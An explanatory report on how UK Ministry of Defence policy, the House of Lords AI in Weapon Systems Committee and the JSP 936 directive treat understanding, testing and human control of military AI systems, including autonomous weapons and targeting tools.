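# The UK Ministry of Defence and the House of Lords on understandable military AI

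## The 2022 policy and what it means by understanding AI

A military commander who receives a target recommendation from a machine-learning system needs to know something about the system to make a good decision about whether to act on it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is the basic British policy on how much understanding is needed. It commits the Ministry to ensuring that the relevant people "appropriately" understand its AI systems and their outputs.

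A fictional case helps show why that adverb matters. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a story that Airwars, a group monitoring civilian harm, built around technology already in use, algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town. In a month they flag twelve sites of unusual activity as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The commander might want to know whether the software flagged it because of the trucks, the times they came and went, or some quirk of the image. Or the commander might want to know how often the software's alerts have proved right in towns like this one and what tends to cause errors. Good testing can answer the second question even if nobody can explain the alert itself.

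British forces are moving towards this kind of work. The Digital Targeting Web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. Noah Sylvia assesses it in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

The reason is hard to supply because of how these systems are made. A machine-learning system finds patterns in sample data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. In a neural network, the most common kind of system for images, training adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until the answers fit the examples. Engineers can inspect every weight afterwards, but a single weight seldom represents a clear concept such as "truck", and each answer depends on a great many weights together. This is why such systems are called "black boxes".

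Explainability is how well someone can account for a system's output in terms a person can follow. It differs from transparency, which is the availability of information about how people built, tested and used the system. A fully transparent supplier could hand over the training data, test results and weights and still be unable to explain why the software picked out the community centre.

The commander's question matters because international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan and order attacks to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid disproportionate harm. Before any attack, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges it to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This review covers the weapon in general,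 so it cannot determine whether a particular building is a lawful target at a particular time. Somebody still has to make that judgement with whatever they know about the system they use for advice.

### Four documents, none of them legislation

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published on 15 June 2022, is a policy statement that sets out what the Ministry of Defence expects of staff and suppliers. It does not change existing legal obligations. The House of Lords, Parliament's upper house, set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023. The committee published its report, "Proceed with Caution", on 1 December 2023, but its recommendations do not bind the government. The UK Government replied in February 2024 with *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), a formal statement of its position to Parliament. In November 2024, the Ministry published *Dependable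 Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, whose "must" clauses are internal rules that bind the Ministry's own staff.

In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a UK Ministry of Defence letter to staff dated 10 June 2026, the then Defence Secretary John Healey and other senior leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and further work on the legal and ethical framework.

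### Ambition, and judging by outcomes

The UK Ministry of Defence published the 2022 policy statement on the same day as a larger companion document, the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). The Strategy's goals were to make the Ministry "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British defence AI industry, and to influence how AI develops worldwide. More than 200 AI research and development programmes were already under way. One project, SPOTTER, used neural networks to pick out objects in classified satellite images so that analysts could watch places around the clock. The Ministry also says openly in the Strategy that it wants AI in weapons.

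The Ministry also expected new technologies to shorten decision times and "tax the limits of human understanding". It saw the difficulty of testing AI systems and explaining the basis for their decisions as a significant risk to its plans.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* sets the terms on which the Ministry intends to pursue the Strategy's aims. The Ministry wants its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and the reasoning behind the ethical principles follows from that.

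The UK Ministry of Defence focuses on outcomes, and would rather explore an ambitious idea and see whether it can be made safe than rule it out at the outset because it involves AI. The paper compares AI to electricity. People planning a large electrical system deal with hazards in design, manufacture, use and disposal, and do more research where they must, without first debating whether electricity is compatible with safety. The Ministry argues that limits set early on would tend to be arbitrary and soon go out of date, but it accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly.

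The comparison is only partly convincing. Engineers can predict what a current will do in a circuit, whereas the Ministry itself lists unpredictable behaviour in new or complex environments among the main problems with AI. It concedes "important differences" between the two technologies but does not discuss them.

The Ministry also concludes from this starting point that problems with a system can have solutions at any stage of its life. If the image software confuses vans with military trucks, the remedy might be better training data, a restriction on where units may use the software, or a second check by an analyst.

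The 2022 policy also says that there may be a strong ethical case for using an AI system that is demonstrably beneficial or leads to a more ethical outcome, and that not using one may be unethical in some cases. It adds that using a system may be unethical if the harm to people outweighs the benefit. The word "demonstrably" makes the ethical case for a system depend on good evidence of how it performs.

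### The five principles

The Ministry wrote its principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on the responsible use of data and AI. The work took over 18 months and drew on more than 100 experts and other interested parties. According to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), they included critics of defence, and workshop participants imagined future military uses of AI and argued over how government should respond. The Ministry also tried the principles out on hypothetical cases. They apply to everything from personnel software to weapons:

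- **Human-centricity:** assess the effects of a system on people, good and bad, across its whole life.
- **Responsibility:** establish clearly which humans answer for a system and how they control it.
- **Understanding:** ensure that relevant people appropriately understand the system and its outputs.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** act in advance to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
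- **Reliability:** show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

The CDEI's summary, published the same day, has a slightly stronger fifth principle. It also requires systems to be demonstrably "safe", and requires these qualities to be regularly monitored, audited and evaluated. The Ministry's headline version has neither requirement, although its supporting text calls for regular review and testing of performance.

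### What "understanding" requires

The third principle applies to AI systems and "their outputs", and it makes the means of understanding them an explicit part of design. The UK Ministry of Defence bases how much a person must understand on the knowledge needed "to act ethically in a given role and with a given system", and sets no general level. An engineer who retrains the image software therefore needs different knowledge from a commander who acts on its alerts, and the same commander needs to know more about a targeting tool than about a program that schedules leave.

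The paper then suggests that this knowledge may include the general characteristics, benefits and limitations of AI. It may also cover a system's purpose, its performance and its "potential fail states" (the ways it can go wrong), as well as the right environment for using it and the situations in which nobody should use it. These topics are only suggestions, but the paper firmly requires people to have suitable training and competence.

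Everything in that list describes the system in general. A commander who had learned all of it might know that the software looks for unusual activity, does worse over towns than over open country, and mistakes delivery vans for military trucks in cloudy weather. The commander might still not know why it selected this community centre. Whether the commander understands the output, as the headline requires, depends on whether understanding means knowing what an alert signifies and how far to rely on it, or knowing what produced it.

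The Ministry addresses the black box problem in the next passage. It says it must be able to verify that its systems work as intended. It accepts that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, but says it must still be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" thoroughly enough to satisfy the people formally accountable for them.

The policy allows an audit of either the system or its outputs, so a completely opaque system could pass. Auditing a system suggests looking inside it, or at least at its data and design. To audit outputs, which can be much simpler, an auditor could take a few hundred past alerts, find out what was at each site, and count the errors. The standard is also internal, because it is met when the accountable people are satisfied, and the paper specifies no error rate or outside examiner to tell them when they should be. The second principle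 offers some protection, under which the senior person answerable for a system's risks should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to those risks.

Judging by its wording, the 2022 policy mostly calls for a good record and a clear sense of a system's limits, rather than for explanations. Under the fifth principle, the Ministry says its personnel need to understand a system's "performance and parameters", and refers back to the third principle for that understanding. The Strategy supports the same reading. In it, the Ministry proposed licensing military AI operators, where appropriate, much as drivers are licensed, and people can drive well without being able to explain how an engine works.

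Straight after the passage on auditing, however, the Ministry adds that mechanisms "to interpret and understand our systems" must be a crucial part of design throughout a system's life. Anyone who thinks a commander is owed an explanation can fairly quote that sentence, but the Ministry sets no test there for how much interpretation is enough, and it has just admitted that full explanation may be out of reach.

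The last part of the principle covers people outside the Ministry. Suppliers, allied forces and civilians also need some understanding of its AI systems, and public consent depends on it. But the Ministry calls absolute transparency about how each system works "neither desirable nor practicable". It offers instead to be open, as far as national security allows, about what its systems do, how it intends to use them and what it does to secure good results. A citizen might learn that the armed forces use image software to find targets, and how they check it, but not how often it makes mistakes.

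### Human involvement in weapons

For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the UK Ministry of Defence also requires "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can supervise the system in real time, or people can set operating parameters beforehand, such as limits on the area, period or class of target. The Ministry decides which is suitable case by case. Its default is to pair people with machines, and it rejects the idea that a more autonomous system is necessarily more capable.

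The 2022 policy gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react, so requiring live human supervision could mean losing the ship. People instead control the system beforehand, by deciding what it may shoot at and when to switch it on.

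This is about the most favourable case for control in advance, because an incoming missile is unlike anything else in the sky and has nobody aboard. The case also shows why the kind of understanding matters. An explanation of the decision to fire would come too late to help anyone on the bridge, so the officer who sets the parameters needs to know beforehand how the system behaves within them and what it would do if an airliner strayed into range. By contrast, the commander studying a flagged building may have an hour or a day, which is enough time to use an explanation if there were one.

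Annex C of the paper turns the requirement into a commitment. It states that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them. The Ministry calls weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable", and holds that weapons operating without such involvement throughout their lifecycle could not satisfy the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law. The commitment is firm, but what it rules out depends on how little involvement would count, and the paper sets no minimum. The ship's defences, for example, are permitted even though they can fire without anyone approving the shot.

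The Ministry took outside advice on AI ethics from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had met three times by June 2022 and, by the Ministry's account, played an important part in shaping the five principles. Its members included a BAE Systems engineer, several academics and Richard Moyes, co-founder of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. But the Ministry appointed the members, a senior Ministry official chaired the meetings, and the panel could only advise. It had no part in making the policy on lethal autonomous weapons or the Ministry's policy on AI safety.

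## The House of Lords committee's case for human control, and the government's reply

The Ministry's ethics panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons, but in 2023 a House of Lords committee examined that policy in public. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested the inquiry, and the House asked the committee to consider the use of AI in weapon systems. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee began taking evidence in March, heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Members also visited the Northwood headquarters, which runs British military operations overseas.

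Several committee members had held senior defence posts. Lord Browne of Ladyton was a former Defence Secretary, Lord Houghton of Richmond a former head of the armed forces, and Lord Hamilton of Epsom a former defence minister. Lord Lisvane, the chairman, had been the most senior official in the House of Commons. UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists thirteen members, including the Bishop of Coventry, at the September session with James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement. Drone Wars UK, which had given written evidence, objected that the committee's members all came from the political and military establishment. Lord Hamilton, by contrast, later said he did not understand why so many of the witnesses came from Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

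### Why control requires knowledge

The Lords committee argued for human control on legal grounds. A person has to answer for an unlawful attack because a weapon cannot. The committee called human decision-making "central to legal accountability" and wanted meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys, so that responsibility would clearly belong to a person. It would be hard to hold an officer responsible for something the officer could neither foresee nor stop.

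One witness gave a different reason for control in oral evidence to a committee of UK Parliament. The witness imagined a weapon that always identified and hit the right target and always complied with the law, but said that today's weapons are not like that, so humans need some control over the decision to use lethal force. On this view, the need for control depends on how often weapons go wrong, and good enough test results would weaken the case for it. The committee also wanted control for the sake of "human moral agency", according to *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of the committee's findings. That reason would apply even to a weapon that never made mistakes.

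The committee admitted that context-appropriate control is hard to define. It said the amount needed depends on factors such as the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the system is used. An officer who sends an armed drone to search an empty valley for ten minutes can foresee most of what it might meet. If the same drone, running the same software, circles a town all day, the officer can foresee much less and so has less control over what happens.

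Transparency is only one item on that list, so a weapon whose workings nobody can follow might still be under adequate control if well-trained people used it briefly in a simple setting. But the committee thought it important for the Ministry to work out a minimum level of human involvement for its systems.

The committee also wanted operators to have "sufficient technical knowledge of how the system operates and its limitations", so that they would have the confidence and capacity to override its decisions.

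In its 36 conclusions and recommendations, which the Ministry of Defence reprinted with its reply, the committee called for "appropriate transparency" in testing standards and for weapons to be reliable and predictable enough for their context before they enter service. It also warned that the training data for a model from an outside supplier may not be open to inspection. The committee did not require an explanation of each decision as a condition of using a weapon, and none of its conclusions or recommendations mentions explainability or black boxes.

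But an operator who can override a weapon still needs a reason to do so in a particular case, and general training may not supply one. Often the reason will come from outside the system. Earl Attlee gave an example when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). A drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, while its soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. The officer in charge has read an intelligence summary suggesting that the enemy's forces are losing cohesion, and realises that the unit has given up, which the drone's software might not recognise. An explanation of the software's choice would add little, because it would correctly report armoured vehicles. To override the drone, the officer needs the intelligence summary, a working link to the drone and time to think.

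Attlee doubted that such control could last in a major war. Both sides in Ukraine jam the signals between drones and their operators, and he argued that a country fighting for survival would have to use drones that could attack without a link to an operator.

### What the government accepted

The government agreed with most of the committee's case for human control, often saying it was already policy. In its reply, the Ministry of Defence accepted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that people must be involved throughout a weapon's life. It said this involvement happens at the many points where authorised and qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what a system does. It therefore includes writing policies before a battle and investigating afterwards.

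The committee had said that human control was particularly important when a weapon selects and attacks targets. The Ministry gave that stage no special status and set no minimum level of human involvement. It said that the type and timing of involvement would vary, with more autonomy at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a complex city. In the April debate the Earl of Minto, speaking for the government as defence minister, promised "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". He assumed that such involvement would ensure control, which the committee had asked the government to demonstrate, but many people can be involved in a weapon's life without any of them having much control over a particular attack.

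The Ministry agreed on training, with the "slight qualification" that operators are unlikely to need the same technical knowledge as a systems or software engineer. That is reasonable, and the committee had asked only for "sufficient" knowledge. But the Ministry also changed the emphasis, saying that its approach would ensure that commanders and operators understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their systems, without repeating the committee's phrase about how a system operates. Someone could know a weapon's capabilities and limitations from test results alone, without knowing how it operates.

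The committee doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon against every situation it might meet. It asked for standards covering data quality, how people and machines work together, transparency and resilience. The Ministry agreed that testing must be rigorous, called its existing processes "robust and effective", and said it would review its standards and update them where necessary. It also promised to examine contract terms requiring suppliers to reveal an appropriate amount about a model, its data and its training. Lord Lisvane complained in the debate that the government had given no detail on how it would create the standards.

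The committee also wanted the Ministry to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated systems, including the mistakes people make. The Ministry said it would study where AI can outperform a person, but that its priority was to get the best from people and machines working together. It is sensible to measure how well they work together, since a tool that is accurate in a laboratory may still mislead a tired analyst.

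Weapons that keep learning after deployment are a particular problem for Article 36 reviews, because the weapon in the field may no longer behave like the one the lawyers approved. The committee asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing them, with thresholds that would trigger a new review. The Ministry replied that reviews are repeated as a system develops, and that a new one would be appropriate if an update materially changed the nature of a weapon, but it gave no threshold. A learning weapon might change gradually, without an update to prompt a new review, and the Ministry accepted that its review process would have to adapt to such systems.

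The Ministry made its clearest concession on the ethics panel. The committee had not found that transparency and challenge were central to the Ministry's approach, as the government claimed they were, and it asked for the panel's papers. By the day of the debate, the Ministry had published the minutes of all six meetings, the membership and the terms of reference. The committee also wanted the panel to consider AI in autonomous weapons. The Ministry replied that the terms of reference already allowed this, but did not explain why the panel had played no part in the policy.

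### The dispute over definitions

The government rejected outright the committee's proposal to define autonomous weapons. Britain once had an unusually narrow definition, which Professor Christian Enemark contrasted with the American definition of 2012 in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The British one required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, so hardly anything would qualify. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reported at the time that an earlier Lords committee on AI had found the British definition "clearly out of step" with definitions elsewhere.

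By 2023 the Ministry had no operational definition at all. It told the Lords committee that terms such as "autonomous weapon" had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that a narrow definition could soon go out of date and hinder international talks. The committee thought that a flexible definition was possible, since other states had adopted them, and that Britain could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in the talks without one. It proposed two:

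- A "fully" autonomous weapon system is one that can find, choose and attack targets "with lethal force" after someone has switched it on, with nothing more for an operator to do.
- A "partially" autonomous weapon system makes some decisions for itself, to a greater or lesser degree, in "critical functions" such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or attacking a target.

In its reply, the Ministry of Defence concentrated on a different objection, that people in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain weapons. It accepted that the committee did not intend this, but called it a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, with Russia at war in Ukraine. It also denied that a definition could settle whether a weapon complies with international humanitarian law.

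Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships at close range, illustrates both sides' concerns. Lord Hamilton told the House that its crew can operate it manually or let it identify and fire on approaching targets automatically. In automatic mode, it appears to be fully autonomous under the committee's wording, unless "lethal force" excludes shooting down a missile with nobody aboard. Yet the Ministry says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. Lord Clement-Jones argued that the lack of a definition lets the Ministry say this.

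The Ministry also objected, fairly, that systems prevented from acting autonomously in practice could be included in arguments for a ban because they are capable of it. The committee's first definition covers what a weapon can do, so it would still apply to a Phalanx whose crew always kept it on manual. The Ministry could have addressed this problem with a definition based on how forces use a weapon, but it did not offer one.

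The government's fear that a British definition would lead to a ban is harder to assess, because it depends on how others would use the definition. Campaigners and some governments do want new law, but the United States had by then used a broad definition for more than a decade without a ban following. The committee itself wanted to prohibit weapons that fail to comply with international humanitarian law, which is a different test from whether they are autonomous.

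Both sides also worried about unscrupulous states. Lord Browne recalled that Professor Taddeo had warned in evidence that loose definitions let such states build autonomous weapons without ever calling them autonomous. The Earl of Minto argued that states that ignore the law could use a definition to constrain states that obey it. Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, suggested an agreed framework if the government could not accept a definition.

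### An international agreement

The committee called for the swift agreement of "an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted Britain to lead the effort. It left open whether this should be a binding treaty or a non-binding text that clarified existing law. Lord Hamilton, who had signed the report, told the House he was certain nothing would come of it.

The government held that international humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons well enough, whatever technology they use. It preferred to work through the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations arms control treaty. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles there on weapons that by their nature could never be used lawfully. It later joined a consensus giving the group until 2025 to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument",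 "without prejudging its nature". That wording let Britain take part without committing to a binding treaty.

The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026. Minto told the House of Lords in April 2024 that the instrument its committee had asked for would be "a gift to our adversaries", because hostile states would ignore it while it restrained Britain. The government therefore supported international standards and continued talks, but resisted new prohibitions.

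The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, partly because it was concerned that people might misunderstand an AI tool's outputs, treating statistical correlations as fact. The government promised only to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI.

### Two cheers, and a call for speed

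Lord Lisvane opened the April debate by giving the reply "two cheers". He welcomed the commitments on human control, operator training and the ethics panel, but wanted a definition and an international instrument. He also said the government had accepted the need to answer to Parliament but had not shown how it would do so. Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the committee's findings up to date, and said the government had ignored the proposal.

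Lord Houghton, by contrast, asked the minister for an assurance that "undue caution" would not hold back progress, and said that some expert witnesses had turned a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical puzzle. He told the House that he advised three companies with an interest in AI for defence. But he also said that the need to preserve human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding. He thought the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulated lethal force remarkably well. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who had not sat on the committee, wanted the Royal Navy to "proceed with speed".

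Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a committee member, was more troubled by opacity. She recalled the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software, and said that opaque algorithms make it hard to judge whether a system is accurate. She also cited reports that Israeli forces in Gaza spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. In that time an operator could hardly use an explanation or check the target against anything else.

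Critics could also say that the committee had changed very little. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a response to the government's reply, described the Lords report as "hardly radical". The Ministry wrote that "proceed with caution" mirrored its existing approach. Many of the commitments in the reply, including the licensing of military AI operators, date from 2022, and the main visible change by April was the publication of the panel's papers. The government promised in its reply to publish JSP 936 in early 2024, but it did not come out until November, after Labour had taken office.

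## What the Ministry's rules now require people to understand

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published Part 1 of JSP 936, which is the directive; Part 2 is guidance. Part 1 applies to all Ministry staff at every stage of a system's life, including scientists who train models, officials who buy them and soldiers who use them. It applies to suppliers indirectly, because project teams must make them show that they can deliver a product as dependable as its use requires.

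The Ministry's rules cover software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that propose courses of action to commanders, and language models used in personnel work. They leave out public search engines, predictive text on phones and, where the risk is low, office assistants such as Microsoft Copilot. The Ministry did not try to define exactly which software counts as AI.

In the Ministry's rules, "must" means an action is compulsory, while "should" means it is recommended good practice, which staff ought to consider and apply "as far as possible in the relevant context". A team can leave out a recommended step without breaking the rules if it has considered the step and has a good reason.

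### Understanding without an explanation

Paragraphs 59 to 65 deal with understanding, which the Ministry bases on both transparency and explainability. It largely gives up on explaining individual machine-learning decisions. It says designers and operators may know well how a neural network learns and how its weights generally produce decisions, yet find it "difficult or impossible" to explain one decision in terms a person could follow. "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", the Ministry continues, so testing is critically important. People can still understand a system's overall risk and performance, and judge whether it is worth using, even if nobody can explain an individual output.

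The technology makes decisions hard to explain, but the Ministry chose to put performance first. An explanation could still be worth having when a commander must decide about one building.

The Ministry requires teams to identify the groups that deal with a system, which may include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. Teams must also analyse what each group does with the system to determine how much understanding it needs. They "should" then put mechanisms in place to provide that understanding. When they share information, they must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account. Where these considerations prevent full visibility, the Ministry recommends, but does not require, that teams find another way to give people enough understanding.

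This does not quite fit the 2022 principle of understanding, which the Ministry repeats word for word in JSP 936. Under that principle, the mechanisms are also a "must". The most natural way to reconcile the passages is to read them as requiring appropriate understanding but giving teams some freedom over how to achieve it.

### Compulsory tests, recommended explanations

The main duties that bear on understanding divide as follows:

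| Subject | Staff must | Staff should |
|---|---|---|
| People's needs | Identify each group and analyse the understanding it needs | Provide mechanisms and explanations suited to each group |
| Performance | Set targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk of failure | Give measures of uncertainty that the various groups can understand |
| Limits | Tell operators and risk owners where the system is meant to work; supply each model with the information people need to judge the risks of using it | Include known errors and weaknesses in that information; identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator |
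| Testing | Test across the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases; demonstrate safe behaviour outside it | Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient |
| Use | Monitor performance and surroundings at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| Workings | | Design models to be interpretable, with interfaces that help users understand their behaviour |

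The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The Ministry warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside those conditions, or guarantee that it will be error-free within them.

The Ministry requires staff to find out how well a system works and where it fails, but only encourages them to find out why it produced a particular answer. This is understandable, because a strict duty to explain every output would rule out many neural networks, including some that perform well. It is harder to see why the Ministry only recommends an expert check on risky outputs, which takes time and skilled staff but needs no technical breakthrough.

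In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence was willing to audit either its systems or their outputs. JSP 936, which puts the 2022 policy into practice, focuses mainly on outputs and requires stronger evidence about them, with compulsory targets, tests and monitoring. The Ministry called mechanisms for interpreting its systems a crucial part of design in 2022, but JSP 936 only recommends interpretable design, using the word "should". It also keeps a weakness of the 2022 wording, because risk owners, the people who answer for a system's risks, still judge whether the evidence is adequate without a maximum error rate from the Ministry.

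### A target-recognition tool under the rules

Suppose the Army wants software that marks probable armoured vehicles in drone video so that an artillery crew can fire at them. The project team must take legal advice at the start and at any later stage where relevant. The team must also carry out an ethical risk assessment and identify everyone the tool could affect, including civilians and the people under attack.

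Because the tool helps to direct fire, it would probably count as "AI in kinetic effects", a phrase the Ministry uses for AI connected with physical force but does not define. Such uses merit "special attention", as do novel and contentious ones. The team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the Ministry's AI policy, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". That sentence is loosely written and does not make clear whether every AI weapon project goes to the unit or only the riskiest.

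The team then rates the risk by its likelihood and impact, and the rating decides who approves the project:

- **Critical or severe:** the second permanent under secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers.
- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments.
- **Moderate or minor:** the organisation running the project, in this case the Army.

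The approval level depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". A tool that could mistake a bus for a troop carrier might first be rated severe. If the team restricts it to open country and has a second analyst check everything it marks, the rating might fall to moderate, and the decision would stay within the Army. The lower rating is sensible if the analyst catches most mistakes. But if the analyst usually agrees with the software, the rating is too low and senior officials may never see the project.

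*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an agreement of August 2026 lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The Army team would have to record where its footage came from and keep separate sets for training, testing and verification. It should also show that the footage is relevant to the places where the tool will operate, because a model trained on footage of Ukrainian fields might do badly in a Baltic forest.

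Testing must cover the whole operational design domain. If that is daylight over open country, the team would include dusk, which is near the domain's boundary, and difficult cases such as a tank under netting. The team must also show that the tool behaves safely outside the domain, such as in thick smoke, where the safest response might be to mark nothing. If the tool takes over work that soldiers now do, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. It may then argue that the tool performs at least as well overall. This partly provides the comparison with human performance that the Lords committee wanted.

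The Army must train and supervise the operators until they are competent. The Ministry wants training to include unusual situations in which operators have to work without the tool, and to help them rely on it more where it does well and less where it does badly. An operator might learn that the software misses vehicles at dusk and often mistakes combine harvesters for tanks. But the rules do not require the tool to show why it marked a particular vehicle, or even how likely it is to be right.

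Once the tool is in service, the Army must monitor its performance and its surroundings. If the tool behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must withdraw it until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. Monitoring matters because a model can lose accuracy as conditions change or an enemy adapts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. The brief adds that the duty to monitor "at an appropriate rate" does not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

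The Ministry accepts that some AI systems will be unable to meet every requirement. Teams may then tailor the rules, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. Part 1 lists no requirement as exempt from tailoring, so in principle teams could relax the performance tests as well as the paperwork.

Paragraph 206 of JSP 936 forbids staff to adopt AI where it presents too much "assurance risk", the risk that the process of checking a system will itself fall short, for example because the system behaves unpredictably or its requirements are vague. This is one of the document's strongest clauses, and it would apply to an opaque tool that nobody could test properly. But it sets no threshold, so it depends on someone being willing to say that the evidence is too weak, perhaps late in an expensive project.

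### How far the Ministry has got

In its cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the rules in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. So some teams may not yet meet even the requirements worded as "must".

Officials had begun trying out the rules before publication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) describe the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency as among those furthest ahead. Officials wanted the panel's advice on these practical efforts "rather than taking feedback on the text" at that stage. The minutes also record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free", because training and technical assurance need money.

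Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have proper assurance. Its board must also send the second permanent under secretary an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements. By October 2025, seventeen organisations had nominated an officer, including the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The Ministry described implementation as "at a formative stage". Every statement identified the shortage of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge.

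That shortage directly affects the duty to train operators. When JSP 936 came out, the Ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so staff had no common standard for deciding when an operator was competent.

The UK Ministry of Defence reported that organisations differ in how they manage AI ethics, and judged that their methods suit their risks. It also said that turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task", and that people working on sensitive projects need timely expert advice. A team building the artillery tool would need that guidance. The Ministry is frank about skills, but its report relies on what the organisations said about themselves. The report does not show how many systems were assessed, what ratings they received or whether anyone rejected a system as too hard to assure. It also does not measure how well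 operators understand the tools they use.

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry's technical hub, published practical guidance in its AI Practitioner's Handbook. The lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook includes templates for model cards, which are short documents that set out a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card gives similar information about the whole system and the environment around it. The artillery crew's commander could learn from the cards that the software does badly at dusk, which improves transparency, but the cards would not explain a particular mark on the screen. The handbook's material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

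The Ministry has also built the AI Model Arena to test models, which went live in March 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The arena tests models in realistic missions with varied inputs and hostile conditions, which produces the kind of evidence JSP 936 calls for. However, CSIS found that the arena was not permanently established and had no defined way to pass its results to the people monitoring a system in service.

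In April 2026 the Ministry opened a three-month procurement route for software and AI. Large contracts had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. CSIS argues that buyers without technical skill cannot meaningfully apply the assurance rules when they buy a system.

The June 2026 letter to staff added to the pressure for speed. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to bring AI into intelligence analysis, planning, the monitoring of electromagnetic signals and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The leaders asked staff to "be bold" and called for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". This need not conflict with training people to calibrate their trust, since someone can use a tool every day and still doubt its answers, but the letter does not make that distinction. It does not mention JSP 936, and the promise to develop the legal and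 ethical framework is the last of eleven actions under "People and Culture". The leaders also promised to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task", which again puts testing first.

Compliance with JSP 936 may be hard to check. For example, staff must label documents, images and other products made with the help of AI, as the foreword to JSP 936 does. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a Freedom of Information request which revealed that the Ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. This is not a breach, since the rules don't require a central record, but without one the Ministry would struggle to tell how often people leave the label off.

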